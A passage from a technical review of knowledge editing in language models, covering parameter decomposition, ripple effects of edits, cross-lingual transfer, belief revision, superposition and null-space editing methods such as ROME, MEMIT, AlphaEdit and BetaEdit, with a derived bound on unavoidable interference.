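The first two terms guard against false explanations. Suppose two pieces cancel each other out, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged. Someone who concluded from this that neither matters would do damage by changing only one. A decomposition could also consist of one invented component for every training example, which would reproduce every output without showing how the network works.

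The model had 67 million weights in four layers. Decomposing its 24 matrices gave about 10,000 working pieces, and an average token needed 205 of them. With all the pieces at full strength, the model's prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces rated important, the error rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The pieces rated important therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

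An adversary could also find combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces that damaged the network's output. The researchers measured the change in output as a divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to search and 40.2 when it had 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition would resist such attacks for longer. They don't expect or want complete resistance, because an adversary can exploit random noise from circuits that an input barely uses.

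### Editing through a component

Bushnaq and colleagues also used one piece to edit the model by hand. In the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, they found several pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed what one of these pieces writes, so that the model would finish every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The new matrix is

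W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ

where v and u are the piece's reading and writing directions, ô is the direction that makes the model predict "o", and α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because this piece gives a negative reading when an emoticon begins.

Like a ROME edit, this is a rank-one change, but its reading direction is one that the model already uses for the job.

The hand edit raised the probability of "o" as intended, but LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a low-rank addition to a matrix, did at least as well. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The LoRA runs also depended on the decomposition, because the researchers picked training examples where the chosen piece mattered. They call the emoticon task cherry-picked, since the model seemed to have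 a few pieces that handled only emoticons.

A more typical skill involves many more pieces. In "< u , v >", the model has to predict where the angle bracket closes. For the prediction after "u", researchers removed the pieces the model could do without even when an adversary varied them, and 162 remained. For the prediction after "v", a looser test left 14, but this set failed completely once the adversary could vary the others. Removing two of the most influential of the 14 from the original model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. The model then gave more probability to other symbols, including ")", so part of its tendency to close brackets had survived.

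In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied decomposition to larger models by relaxing some of these requirements. Their method checks the pieces against the output of the matrix being decomposed, not the model's final answer. It also ties each piece to a feature, a recognisable pattern in the activations. They decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, but only one in Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion weights.

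To test whether the pieces in Qwen-3-8B were interpretable, the researchers asked a language model to pick the odd one out from five examples, four of which activated the same piece. The model was right 57 per cent of the time for these pieces and 22 per cent of the time for pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

Cao and colleagues then deleted the pieces that most affected a chosen feature, and divided the change in that feature by the change in the others. In Qwen-3-8B, this ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they deleted random pieces. It was still only 0.053, which suggests that most of the change fell on features they did not mean to change. They also left out the requirement that the output survive every combination of deletions, after finding that it had mixed or harmful effects on their results. The effect of deleting several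 pieces at once is therefore less certain.

### How far an edit reaches

Finding the right weights does not ensure that an edit carries over to related facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines "ripple effects" as the further updates that an edited fact implies. On the paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, prominent editing methods often missed these updates.

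Suppose ROME edits a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. A person who learned that the tower was in Paris would work out that it is in France, that visitors pay for tickets in euros, and that Seattle has lost a landmark. The edit does not guarantee that the model's other outputs will reflect any of these consequences.

- **Country.** Later layers may read the country from the same value vector as the city, but nothing in ROME's search for that vector requires the country to change.
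- **Currency.** This takes two steps, from the tower to its location and from there to the money used. Later layers would have to treat the new vector as they treat an ordinary mention of Paris. The search only ensures that "Paris" comes out as the final answer.
- **Landmarks in Seattle.** This question doesn't mention the Space Needle, so the matrix receives a different key.

The formula for a ROME edit gives the effect on a different key exactly. For any other key k₂, the output of the matrix changes by

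(W′ − W)k₂ = α(v − Wk), where α = kᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here α measures how strongly the edit carries over, and it is 1 for the edited key. Every other input gets the same change, multiplied by its own α. An editor wants α to be close to 1 for a rephrased question or a translation and close to 0 for a neighbouring subject, but α depends only on the directions of the keys, not on meaning. This probably helps explain why edits that survive rephrasing tend to disturb neighbouring facts.

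Even an α of 1 would not help with the question about Seattle's landmarks. The model should become less likely to answer "Space Needle", but the edit would make it more likely to answer "Paris".

### One fact in five languages

A translated question has the same right answer as the original, so it tests how far an edit carries over to another copy of the same fact. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in English and asked about them in five languages. The table gives the share of CounterFact questions on which Llama-3.1-8B preferred the new answer after editing with AlphaEdit.

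| Language of the question | New answer preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 97.0 |
| German | 89.6 |
| Hindi | 58.7 |
| Chinese | 57.9 |
| Urdu | 54.1 |

AlphaEdit gives the clearest comparison, because the other editors did badly even in English. ROME reached 50.8 per cent there and MEMIT 5.2.

Part of the loss comes from the keys. In Llama-3.1-8B, α between English and German peaked at about 0.4, near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer, so less than 8% of the change reached the translated question. Editing many facts in one batch made this worse, because stray signals from the other facts interfered with each fact's weak signal.

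The remaining loss comes from the values. Let r₁ be the change that the edit makes to the output for the English question, and r₂ the change that the other language needs. The edit delivers αr₁, which leaves a gap of r₂ − αr₁. Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part along r₁, equal to γr₁, and a part at right angles to it, written r₂⊥. The squared gap, relative to the squared length of r₁, is then

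(γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

Changing the edit's strength can shrink the first term but not the second. For example, if r₂ is as long as r₁ and at 60 degrees to it, γ is 0.5 and the second term is 0.75, so three-quarters of the squared gap remains even with the ideal α of 0.5. Verma and colleagues found that the second term was large for every language, model and editing method they tested, and they consider it the main obstacle.

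However, a low α does not always lead to wrong answers. German questions succeeded nearly 90 per cent of the time although α never rose far above 0.4. The new answer only has to become more probable than the old one, and editors usually push it well beyond that point. Shared spelling may also help. Verma and colleagues cite earlier work by Ifergan and others, which found that edits carry over better between languages with the same script.

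Verma and colleagues also prove a limit on correcting the gap afterwards. If the editor uses only the change made in English, it can't recover the part of r₂ that varies independently of that change. The proof does not cover an editor that also uses the keys, the wording of the question or the identity of the language. The limit therefore applies to methods that work from one language. A more capable editor could avoid it by computing the right key and value in Hindi and adding them to the batch, though this takes more edits.

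Another option is to retrain the network to represent matching sentences in different languages more similarly. Doing this in some middle and late layers raised α substantially, but the gains in transfer were mixed and the model lost some ability on other tasks. The values still differed between languages even when the keys matched.

### When nobody knows what else should change

An editor can look up some consequences of an edit, such as the currency of France, but others have no agreed answer. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that editing inherits the difficulties of belief revision, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational person should respond to new information.

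One example is the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. If it were true, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but in many cases no one can say which world is most similar. Ordinary corrections raise the same problem. Knowing that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street isn't enough to work out where they live now.

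The right conclusion from an edit also depends on what the model already believes. Rational people with different assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so an odd answer after an edit may mean that the edit failed or that the model reasoned sensibly from unusual beliefs. Even experts may disagree about likelihoods. If an edit adds the fact that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the model's estimate of the chance that it is venomous should change, but few people could say by how much.

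It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs of its own to revise. A model trained on text by many authors may represent what each kind of author would say. An edit might then change what one kind of author would say and leave the others unchanged, which would look like a failure to generalise.

### The test against an ideal reasoner

To get questions with exact answers, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata, an open database of facts, in which some facts make others more likely. For instance, where a person studied affects their probable occupation, and where they were born affects their probable citizenship. They trained a model with 83 million weights on sentences about 100,000 such facts, and it memorised more than 90 per cent of them.

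They compared it with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates its initial probabilities by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. To predict someone's occupation, this reasoner takes each place where the person may have studied, multiplies its probability by the share of its students who entered that occupation, and adds up the results. Suppose an edit makes one university 95 per cent likely, and 60 per cent of its students became politicians, compared with 5 per cent of students elsewhere. The chance that the person is a politician is then 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 57 per cent.

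One edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied, from "scions" to San Salvador University. For the ideal reasoner, this also changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. In the edited model, the university changed but the occupation did not change to match. The edit also did not carry over to the same sentence with the words "is true" added at the end.

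The table shows how often the model's answers matched the ideal reasoner's. It includes only edits that changed the ideal reasoner's answer to a related question about the same subject.

| Question | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| The related fact that should change | 97 | 1 |
| The edited relation, for another subject | 91 | 90 |

The score was 1 per cent mostly because the model kept its old answer when the right answer changed. The test used only one editor, a rank-one version of LoRA. The model was also small, and it handled "and", "or" and "not" badly even before any edit, so its errors in logic are weak evidence about editing.

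The standard is open to dispute. The ideal reasoner infers Coates's occupation only from where she studied, and its formula leaves out sentences that state her occupation outright. This is correct in the artificial world, where education is the only thing about a person that affects their occupation, but the language model had no guarantee of that. If it was trained on many sentences saying that Coates was a producer, it would be reasonable for it to keep that belief after learning that she went to a different university. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the ideal reasoner the true pattern of dependencies, and that other reasoners are possible.

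### Leaving it to the editor's judgement

A capable editor could make a reasonable choice even when an edit's consequences have no settled answer, although the edit would be hard to grade. People do this without a theory of possible worlds. Someone who hears that the prime minister has moved leaves the new address open until they learn more. Similarly, an editor could work out the certain consequences, assign sensible probabilities to the likely ones, and teach the model to express uncertainty about the rest. Where experts disagree about a probability, the editor could choose any value in the range they defend.

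Retraining has the same problem, since new text can leave the same questions open. When an edit records a real change, the missing answers are often available, because someone will report, for example, the prime minister's new address. The problem is worst for invented facts, such as a Space Needle in Paris, and most editing benchmarks consist of these. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues recommend testing instead with real events that happened after the model was trained.

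People also have an advantage over current editing methods, in that they rarely work out the consequences of a new belief until a question comes up. A language model can sometimes do the same with a fact in its prompt, but not reliably. There is some evidence that training already gives models a limited ability to revise beliefs sensibly. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues cite work by Krasheninnikov and others in which models learned more from sources that had proved informative. But ordinary training never requires a model to adjust its other beliefs to fit a new fact, so a few steps of fine-tuning may not use any such ability.

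If an editor can't rely on the model to infer the consequences of a new fact, it has to write them in beforehand. If a fact has 20 consequences, and each needs an edit in both directions and in five languages, one correction takes 200 edits. A hundred corrections would take 20,000, about as many edits as in the longest reported runs. The editor can use judgement to choose the consequences that matter most, but the ones it leaves out will remain inconsistent with the new fact.

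### Behaviour without a compact location

Better tools for reading weights would remove several of these obstacles. An editor that could find every key leading to a fact could change the fact's translations and reversed forms together. An editor with access to the directions a model already reads would not have to estimate them from text samples. In under two years, parameter decomposition has gone from toy networks to a complete small language model and single matrices in much larger ones, so the present gaps in its maps of the weights may not last.

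The maps may still not show a small, separate part for every behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and note that a network without this property could not be split into working parts. They leave open whether a real network has one true set of mechanisms. Cao and colleagues point out that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions.

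A small edit can change a behaviour even when that behaviour is spread over many weights. ROME can change a model's answer about a fact by editing layers where tracing finds little sign of that fact. GPT-6 Astra improved a small model's mathematics by rewriting a single column, which almost certainly did not contain everything the model needed for mathematics. Small edits can work by overriding a behaviour or by strengthening one that the rest of the network already supports.

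Removing a behaviour is harder, because the editor has to block every route to it. As the bracket example shows, a skill can partly survive the loss of its strongest pieces. In principle, an editor could change all 162 pieces, or many thousands in a larger model. But finding them all may take a lot of computation, and changing pieces that also serve other behaviours could damage those behaviours too.

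Diffuse storage is therefore a limit of the network's current weights. Retraining can change a behaviour without anyone finding where it is stored, and a network trained differently might keep its skills more separate. For a given set of weights, the smallest side effect an edit can have depends on how much the directions used for different tasks overlap.

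## Superposition and the smallest possible side effect

Trained networks have far more to store than they have dimensions, so they don't store each fact in its own direction at right angles to all the rest. If they did, an editor could change any fact without changing the others.

### Why networks overlap their features

A feature is something, such as a topic, a language or the identity of a building, that a network represents as a direction in its activations. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then recover the list. When there were five features and two dimensions, and the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and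 dropped the other three. When the features were rare enough, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. A feature active with strength 1 therefore also produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes the positive readings as the harmful ones. The toy networks set negative readings to zero and can suppress a reading of 0.31 by subtracting a small constant.

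This works less well when several features are active at once, because their false readings add up, but that seldom happens when features are rare. If each of the five features is active 1 per cent of the time, then when one is active, the other four are all inactive 96 per cent of the time. If each is active half the time, this falls to 6 per cent. Dropping a feature causes an error every time it appears, so a network with rare features does better to keep them all and accept some overlap. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare ones together causes less error. Most individual facts are rare in this sense. Very little text mentions the Space Needle, for example.

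Elhage and colleagues also got toy networks to compute with overlapping features, using the absolute value function as a test. They suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own dimension.

Overlap causes more problems when someone edits the network. During normal use, it causes trouble mainly when two overlapping features are active together, which is rare enough that the network can still train well. An edit changes the matrix permanently, so a key that overlaps with the edited one gets a different output every time it occurs, even if the two never occur together.

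### Measuring the overlap between facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues worked out how this interference builds up under ROME. Adding up the changes from n edits gives the total shift in the output for some other key kⱼ:

Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)(vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ)

The coefficient p is the same as α, the share of an edit that carries over to another key. The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and the one it replaces. The formula applies to earlier edits as well as to original knowledge, so the first edit in a run receives interference from all the later ones and the last receives none.

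The gap can't be zero, or there would be nothing to edit, so the shift from each edit is zero only if p is zero. This happens when the two keys are at right angles after whitening, which means multiplying each key by C^(−1/2). Whitening rescales the space so that ordinary keys use every direction equally.

The researchers computed p for every pair of 128 CounterFact facts that all their models completed correctly, to see how often p is zero in practice. They tested 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, the largest with 13 billion weights, and found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values of p were close to zero, but a few were much larger.

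Larger models had less overlap. In the first layer, the twentieth-largest value of p was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. For other comparisons, the researchers used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values are near the centre and a few are far from it. Kurtosis rose with model size in the three families they compared, and it was higher in early layers than in late ones. However, it measures overlap only indirectly, because a few extreme pairs can raise it without the typical overlap falling.

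In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so the peak near zero would appear even if the model stored its facts in random directions. The peak may therefore be weaker evidence than Hu and colleagues suggest for their view that models store facts as close to right angles as their limited room allows. The large values are more informative, because chance alone would almost never produce them.

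### Pairs that share a key

Some of the largest values of p are between facts that have little to do with each other. In GPT-J's first layer, p was 1.00 between Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that these facts are bound together, and that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer would also change Bukovsky's.

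A simpler explanation is that the bound pairs may reflect where the edit is made more than how the model stores the facts. The researchers recorded each key at the last token of the subject, and all the pairs with a value of 1.00 in GPT-J have matching endings, such as Trabaud and Rambaud, Ulyanov and Nekrasov, and the Kingdom of Afghanistan and Afghanistan. The next-largest value in that layer was only 0.13. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward part of each layer in parallel, so its first feed-forward part receives only the current token. If two names end in the same token, their keys there must be identical, whatever comes before.

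Editors normally write to later layers, where attention can already have brought in the rest of the name. Hu and colleagues report that other pairs overlap in those layers, so moving the edit there doesn't entirely remove the problem. But where the edit is made matters a great deal. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) showed this by moving the edit to a different token, using the same kind of editor on Llama-3 with keys taken either from the subject or from the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is".

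| Place of the key | Success after 300 edits (%) | Success after 2,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject | 96.8 | 95.6 |
| Last token of the prompt | 54.7 | 0.0 |

The model and the facts were the same in both rows. Many prompts end in the same word, so their keys were much more alike and the edits overwrote one another.

### Separating keys that overlap

Hu and colleagues claim that lossless editing is possible only without superposition. This is correct for ROME's formula with a fixed C, because the formula determines in advance how much of the edit each other key receives. An editing method that is given the keys to protect can have smaller side effects.

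Two keys of length 1 lie in a plane, k = (1, 0) and k₂ at 60 degrees to it. If C is the identity matrix, a ROME edit that changes the output for k also changes the output for k₂ by half as much. Another editor could add δqᵀ to the matrix, where δ is the desired change in the output for k and q ≈ (1, −0.58). The product of q with k is 1, so the output for k changes by the full δ. The product of q with k₂ is zero, so the output for k₂ doesn't change, even though the keys are not perpendicular.

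A clean edit requires a larger change to the matrix. The vector q has length 1.15 here, and in general its length is 1 divided by the sine of the angle between the keys. At 10 degrees the length would be 5.8, and any third key pointing along q would receive a shift nearly six times the size of the edit. A clean edit is impossible only when the two keys lie on the same line, as the bound pairs do.

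With more keys, a clean edit requires linear independence. An editor can change the output for k without changing any other output if and only if k is not a weighted sum of the other keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), by Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, relies on the same condition to write a batch of facts exactly. Gupta and colleagues note that an editor can check for dependent keys beforehand and drop them from the batch, and they did not find dependence to be an issue in practice.

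At most d keys with d entries each can be linearly independent. Even in GPT-2 Small, each key has 3,072 entries, far more than the 128 facts that Hu and colleagues compared. Unless some of those facts had keys that were identical or otherwise linearly dependent, an editor could have changed any one fact without affecting the other 127. Hu and colleagues measured how much interference ROME would cause among these facts, but not how much is unavoidable.

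### Three keys in two dimensions

Interference becomes unavoidable when the keys outnumber the dimensions. The smallest interesting case has three keys of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. They add up to zero:

k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0

The vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ add up to zero, so the outputs Wk₁, Wk₂ and Wk₃ also add up to zero for any weight matrix W. If an editor changes the output for k₁ by δ, the changes in the other two outputs must add up to −δ.

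The editor can choose how to divide this change. Giving −δ/2 to each key minimizes the sum of the squared changes, at half the squared size of δ. Giving all of it to k₃ leaves k₂ untouched but doubles the sum. This may still be better if k₃ hardly ever occurs or if nothing depends on its exact output. No choice removes the interference, and gradient descent on the same matrix would be subject to the same restriction.

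### The least interference an edit can cause

The same reasoning gives a bound for any number of keys. The derivation below uses only the ROME formula and ordinary least squares, but it is not taken from the works cited here.

Suppose there are n keys and C is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over all of them, including the key k to be edited. Among all changes to the matrix that shift the output for k by δ, ROME's has the smallest total squared effect on the n outputs. It shifts the output for key kᵢ by αᵢδ, where αᵢ = kᵀC⁻¹kᵢ / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Define

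h = kᵀC⁻¹k

Statisticians call this quantity leverage. It lies between 0 and 1, and it measures how far a key uses directions that the other keys don't. Adding up the squares of the αᵢ gives

Σᵢ αᵢ² = kᵀC⁻¹(Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)C⁻¹k / h² = kᵀC⁻¹k / h² = 1/h

One of the terms belongs to the edited key itself, for which α is 1. The least total squared interference with the other keys is therefore

(1/h − 1)‖δ‖²

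When h is 1, the key is independent of the others and the interference is zero. In the three-key example, C is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so h is 2/3 and the formula gives half of ‖δ‖², as before.

The leverages of all n keys add up to the number of dimensions d, because Σ kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ is the trace of C⁻¹C. The average leverage is then d/n. The average of 1/h is at least 1 divided by the average of h, so the average of the bound over all keys is at least

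(n/d − 1)‖δ‖²

for edits of equal size. It equals this value when all the leverages are equal.

In Llama-3-8B, each feed-forward key has 14,336 entries. The next table shows the root-mean-square shift that one edit causes in the output for another key, as a percentage of the edit's own size, when leverages are equal. The last column is for 1,000 edits whose shifts point in unrelated directions, so the squares of the shifts add up.

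| Keys to preserve | Shift from one edit | Shift from 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,336 (all independent) | 0% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 0.44% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.77% | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.83% | 26% |
| No limit | 0.84% | 26% |

Nobody knows how many distinct keys a language model needs to preserve, but above about 100,000 the exact number has little effect on the typical shift. The shift approaches 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each key, so a matrix with four times as many entries per key would halve it. This fits the finding that facts overlap less in larger models.

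For a single edit, 0.8 per cent is very little, and most of it will probably not affect later layers, but the side effects of many edits accumulate. Solving for all 1,000 edits in one batch would not reduce the expected total if the edits are unrelated, because each edit would also have to leave the other edited keys at their targets. This accumulation is separate from the runaway growth that makes models collapse, and fixing that growth would not remove it.

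Interference also varies widely around the average. A key that uses a direction few others use has a leverage near 1, and editing it has almost no side effect. The leverages add up to a fixed number, so not every key can have one near 1. Keys close to the edited one receive much more than 0.8 per cent of the interference, which is probably one reason the losses in long editing runs are clearest in neighbouring facts.

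An editor can also choose which keys to protect most. Counting a key ten times in C makes the solution protect that key more and other keys less. ROME and its successors effectively weight keys by how often they appear in Wikipedia. An editor who knew which outputs mattered most could choose better weights, but the total side effect would still be at least the minimum.

### When interference changes an answer

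The bound limits how far outputs move, but a moved output may still lead to the same answer. The simplest linear memory is a sum of outer products, one for each association. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) splits the score of a correct answer in such a memory into a signal from the matching association and cross-talk from all the others. Retrieval works as long as the right answer still scores highest. This is why a memory with d dimensions can hold far more than d associations. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) puts the limit on the order of d², apart from a logarithmic factor.

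Editing experiments show a similar tolerance. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 unrelated exact edits to one Llama-sized matrix would shift other outputs by about 83 per cent of an edit's size. Yet Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, kept almost all its general knowledge after 10,000 edits with the batch-equivalent editor. That editor worked on several layers and did not require every edit to be exact, so the actual shifts were probably smaller. Later layers may also have absorbed some of them.

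A moderate shift can erase a narrow lead but not a wide one, which would explain why the damage seems to affect mostly facts that a model has learned only weakly.

### Editing in the null space

Some editing methods are designed to avoid interference entirely. *AlphaEdit* (2024), by Fang, Jiang and colleagues, confines each edit to the null space of a set of keys, which consists of the input directions in which a matrix can change without altering its output for any of those keys.

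Write K₀ for the matrix whose columns are the keys to preserve. AlphaEdit breaks K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the preserved keys use it. The directions with an eigenvalue of zero make up the null space. If U contains these directions as columns, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps the part of any vector that lies in the null space and removes the rest. An edit of the form ΔP then satisfies

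(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

because PK₀ is zero. The preserved outputs stay the same however large the edit is. The 60-degree example is a small case of this method. With k₂ as the only preserved key, the null space is the line perpendicular to it, and q lies along that line.

The guarantee allows edits only if the null space contains a nonzero vector. In GPT-2 XL, each key has 6,400 entries, so 6,400 independent keys are enough to span the whole space. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), by Gupta, Lu and colleagues, notes that MEMIT's sample of keys to preserve comes from 44 million tokens. Liu, Liu and Li point out that AlphaEdit's matrix K₀K₀ᵀ therefore typically has no zero eigenvalue. The true null space then contains only the zero vector, and an editor that strictly respected the guarantee could not change anything. AlphaEdit gets around this by treating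 every eigenvalue below a threshold, such as 0.02, as zero.

A smaller sample of preserved keys would leave a true null space, but the guarantee would cover only the keys in that sample. Any other key could have a large component in the directions the sample missed.

### How much leaks through

To measure the effect of the threshold, Liu, Liu and Li applied 2,000 edits to Llama-3, one at a time, and tracked how far the outputs for the preserved keys moved. With a true null space, the shift would be zero. Under AlphaEdit it kept growing, and it was often larger than under MEMIT, which has no null-space guarantee. This is probably because MEMIT penalizes changes to the preserved outputs. AlphaEdit omits this penalty because the projection was supposed to make it unnecessary.

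BetaEdit, their own method, puts the penalty back. About every 1,000 edits, it also recomputes the projection with the keys of past edits added to the protected set. With neither change, Llama-3 had collapsed by 5,000 CounterFact edits. With both, the success rate was 89.0 per cent after 5,000 edits and 73.2 per cent after 10,000.

The penalty brings back the trade-off that the null space was meant to remove. A weak penalty let the model collapse, and a very strong one preserved neighbouring facts but made edits fail. MEMIT has the same trade-off. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, set the weight on old knowledge to 15,000 for GPT-J. When Liu, Liu and Li doubled this weight in Llama-3, the matrix changed less but the edits worked less well.

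BetaEdit is still far from the smallest possible side effect. After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama-3 gave the correct top answer to 10.2 per cent of neighbouring questions, down from 21.8 per cent before editing. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit barely lowered this score over the same number of edits, so most of BetaEdit's loss must come from its procedure rather than from a lack of room in the weights.

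### What the projection contributes

If the null space is only approximate, something else may explain why AlphaEdit outlasts older editors. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by examining the method's components. In the Llama-3 layer it studied, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions had eigenvalues above the default threshold. AlphaEdit removes only those directions, so its projection matrix there is almost the identity.

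They then switched off only the projection. Scores for edit success, rephrased questions and neighbouring facts stayed nearly the same over most of the settings they tried. The important part was a general penalty on the size of the change. Successive changes to the weights grew by many orders of magnitude with a penalty of 0.00001, but stayed bounded with 0.001 or more. This fits the evidence that controlling growth prevents collapse.

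Lowering the threshold makes the projection remove more directions. When the researchers did this, neighbouring facts survived better, but edit success and performance on rephrased questions fell sharply, because new edits need the same directions that old facts use. Verma and colleagues likewise say that AlphaEdit's projection weakens an edit most when the edit's key lies largely in the crowded directions.

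FisherEdit replaces the projection with a penalty on changing each weight, proportional to how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. It estimates sensitivity from the squared gradients on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, Llama-3 scored 75.7 on neighbouring facts with these penalties and 72.2 with equal penalties for all weights.

FisherEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit is less secure. In the main comparison, it led on neighbouring facts by 75.7 to 73.3. When the researchers shuffled the order of the edits and averaged three runs, the scores were 73.9 and 73.8, though FisherEdit still led by 2.5 points on rephrased questions. Knowing more about which weights matter may reduce interference, but in this test it did not reliably protect neighbouring facts better than AlphaEdit, the method FisherEdit was meant to improve.

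### The guarantee in independent tests

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the method with the original code and increased the number of edits from 3,000 to 10,000, in batches of 100. The table gives their CounterFact scores.

| Model | Neighbouring facts, unedited | Neighbouring facts, 2,000 edits | Success, 2,000 edits | Success, 5,000 edits | Success, 10,000 edits |
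|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 89.5 | 69.0 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.1 | 66.5 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-J | 83.4 | 75.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1 | 66.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |

The scores at 2,000 edits closely match those in the original paper for the three models it covered. Scores for neighbouring facts had already fallen by 8 to 21 points by then, so the guarantee did not protect those facts even in the range where the method works well.

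By 5,000 edits, success had fallen to the level of guessing in all four models. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up. GPT-J's recovery to 97.8 per cent after more edits makes this doubtful, since further edits should not empty a space that earlier ones filled, but Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or comes from the evaluation. Liu, Liu and Li also found AlphaEdit still working in GPT-J after 5,000 edits, with 95.9 per cent success on a stricter test. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text, and could not establish whether the editing or a fault in the released code caused it.

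The method failed almost completely on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The researchers suspect that the models' designs are the cause. Gemma-2, for example, rescales the output of each feed-forward part before adding it to the running total, so the change that reaches later layers differs from the one the editor computed. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence because the model's scores were close to guessing before any edit.

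Combining edits from different sources can also break the guarantee. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) considers several institutions that each edit a copy of the same model and then merge the changes. Each institution's own change lay almost entirely inside the approximate null space, but with a standard merging rule, up to 14 per cent of the combined change fell outside it. In GPT-2 XL, edit success fell from 97.1 to 79.7 per cent. The rule multiplied each change by a matrix that mixed protected directions with free ones. A rule designed to match AlphaEdit's formula kept the merged change inside the space and recovered most of the lost success.

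### One matrix and the whole network

The least-interference bound holds for one matrix and a fixed set of keys. Under those conditions, it applies to every editing method, however capable, and to retraining that changes only that matrix. Editing several of the network's matrices together loosens the bound.

Each layer adds its output to the running total, so a change spread over several layers acts like a change to one wider matrix. In that matrix, the key for a fact is the fact's keys from all the edited layers, joined end to end. Editing all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B gives a combined key of 458,752 entries. If the edits left the keys unchanged, the bound for a million keys and equal leverages would fall from 0.83 to 0.11 per cent for one edit, and from 26 to 3.4 per cent for 1,000 edits. The real gain would be smaller, because a change in an early layer alters the keys in later ones, and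 a fact's keys in neighbouring layers probably have much in common.

The keys can also change, since they depend on the weights of earlier layers. In the three-key example, if an earlier layer moves k₁ slightly out of the plane, the three keys become linearly independent, and an editor can change the output for one without changing the outputs for the other two. Adding a neuron can have the same effect, because it gives every key one more entry.

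Unavoidable interference is therefore a limit of the present weights. It comes from the directions that training happened to assign, and an editor that can reassign them does not have to accept it. But changing an earlier layer affects every input that passes through it and every later matrix that reads the new keys. An editor that moves some keys apart must also correct all of those matrices, or find a way to separate the keys without moving existing ones.

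## Making room by changing the network

If an editor can add parts to a network, it can separate overlapping keys without moving any of them. This removes some of the interference that is unavoidable in a fixed matrix, but it requires more parameters or computing power, or makes the network less capable.

### One neuron for one edit

In the three-key example, the keys add up to zero, so a change to the matrix that shifts the output for k₁ must shift at least one other output too. Now add a neuron that reads along k₁, sets negative readings to zero and writes the desired change δ. The output becomes

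Wx + δ max(0, k₁·x)

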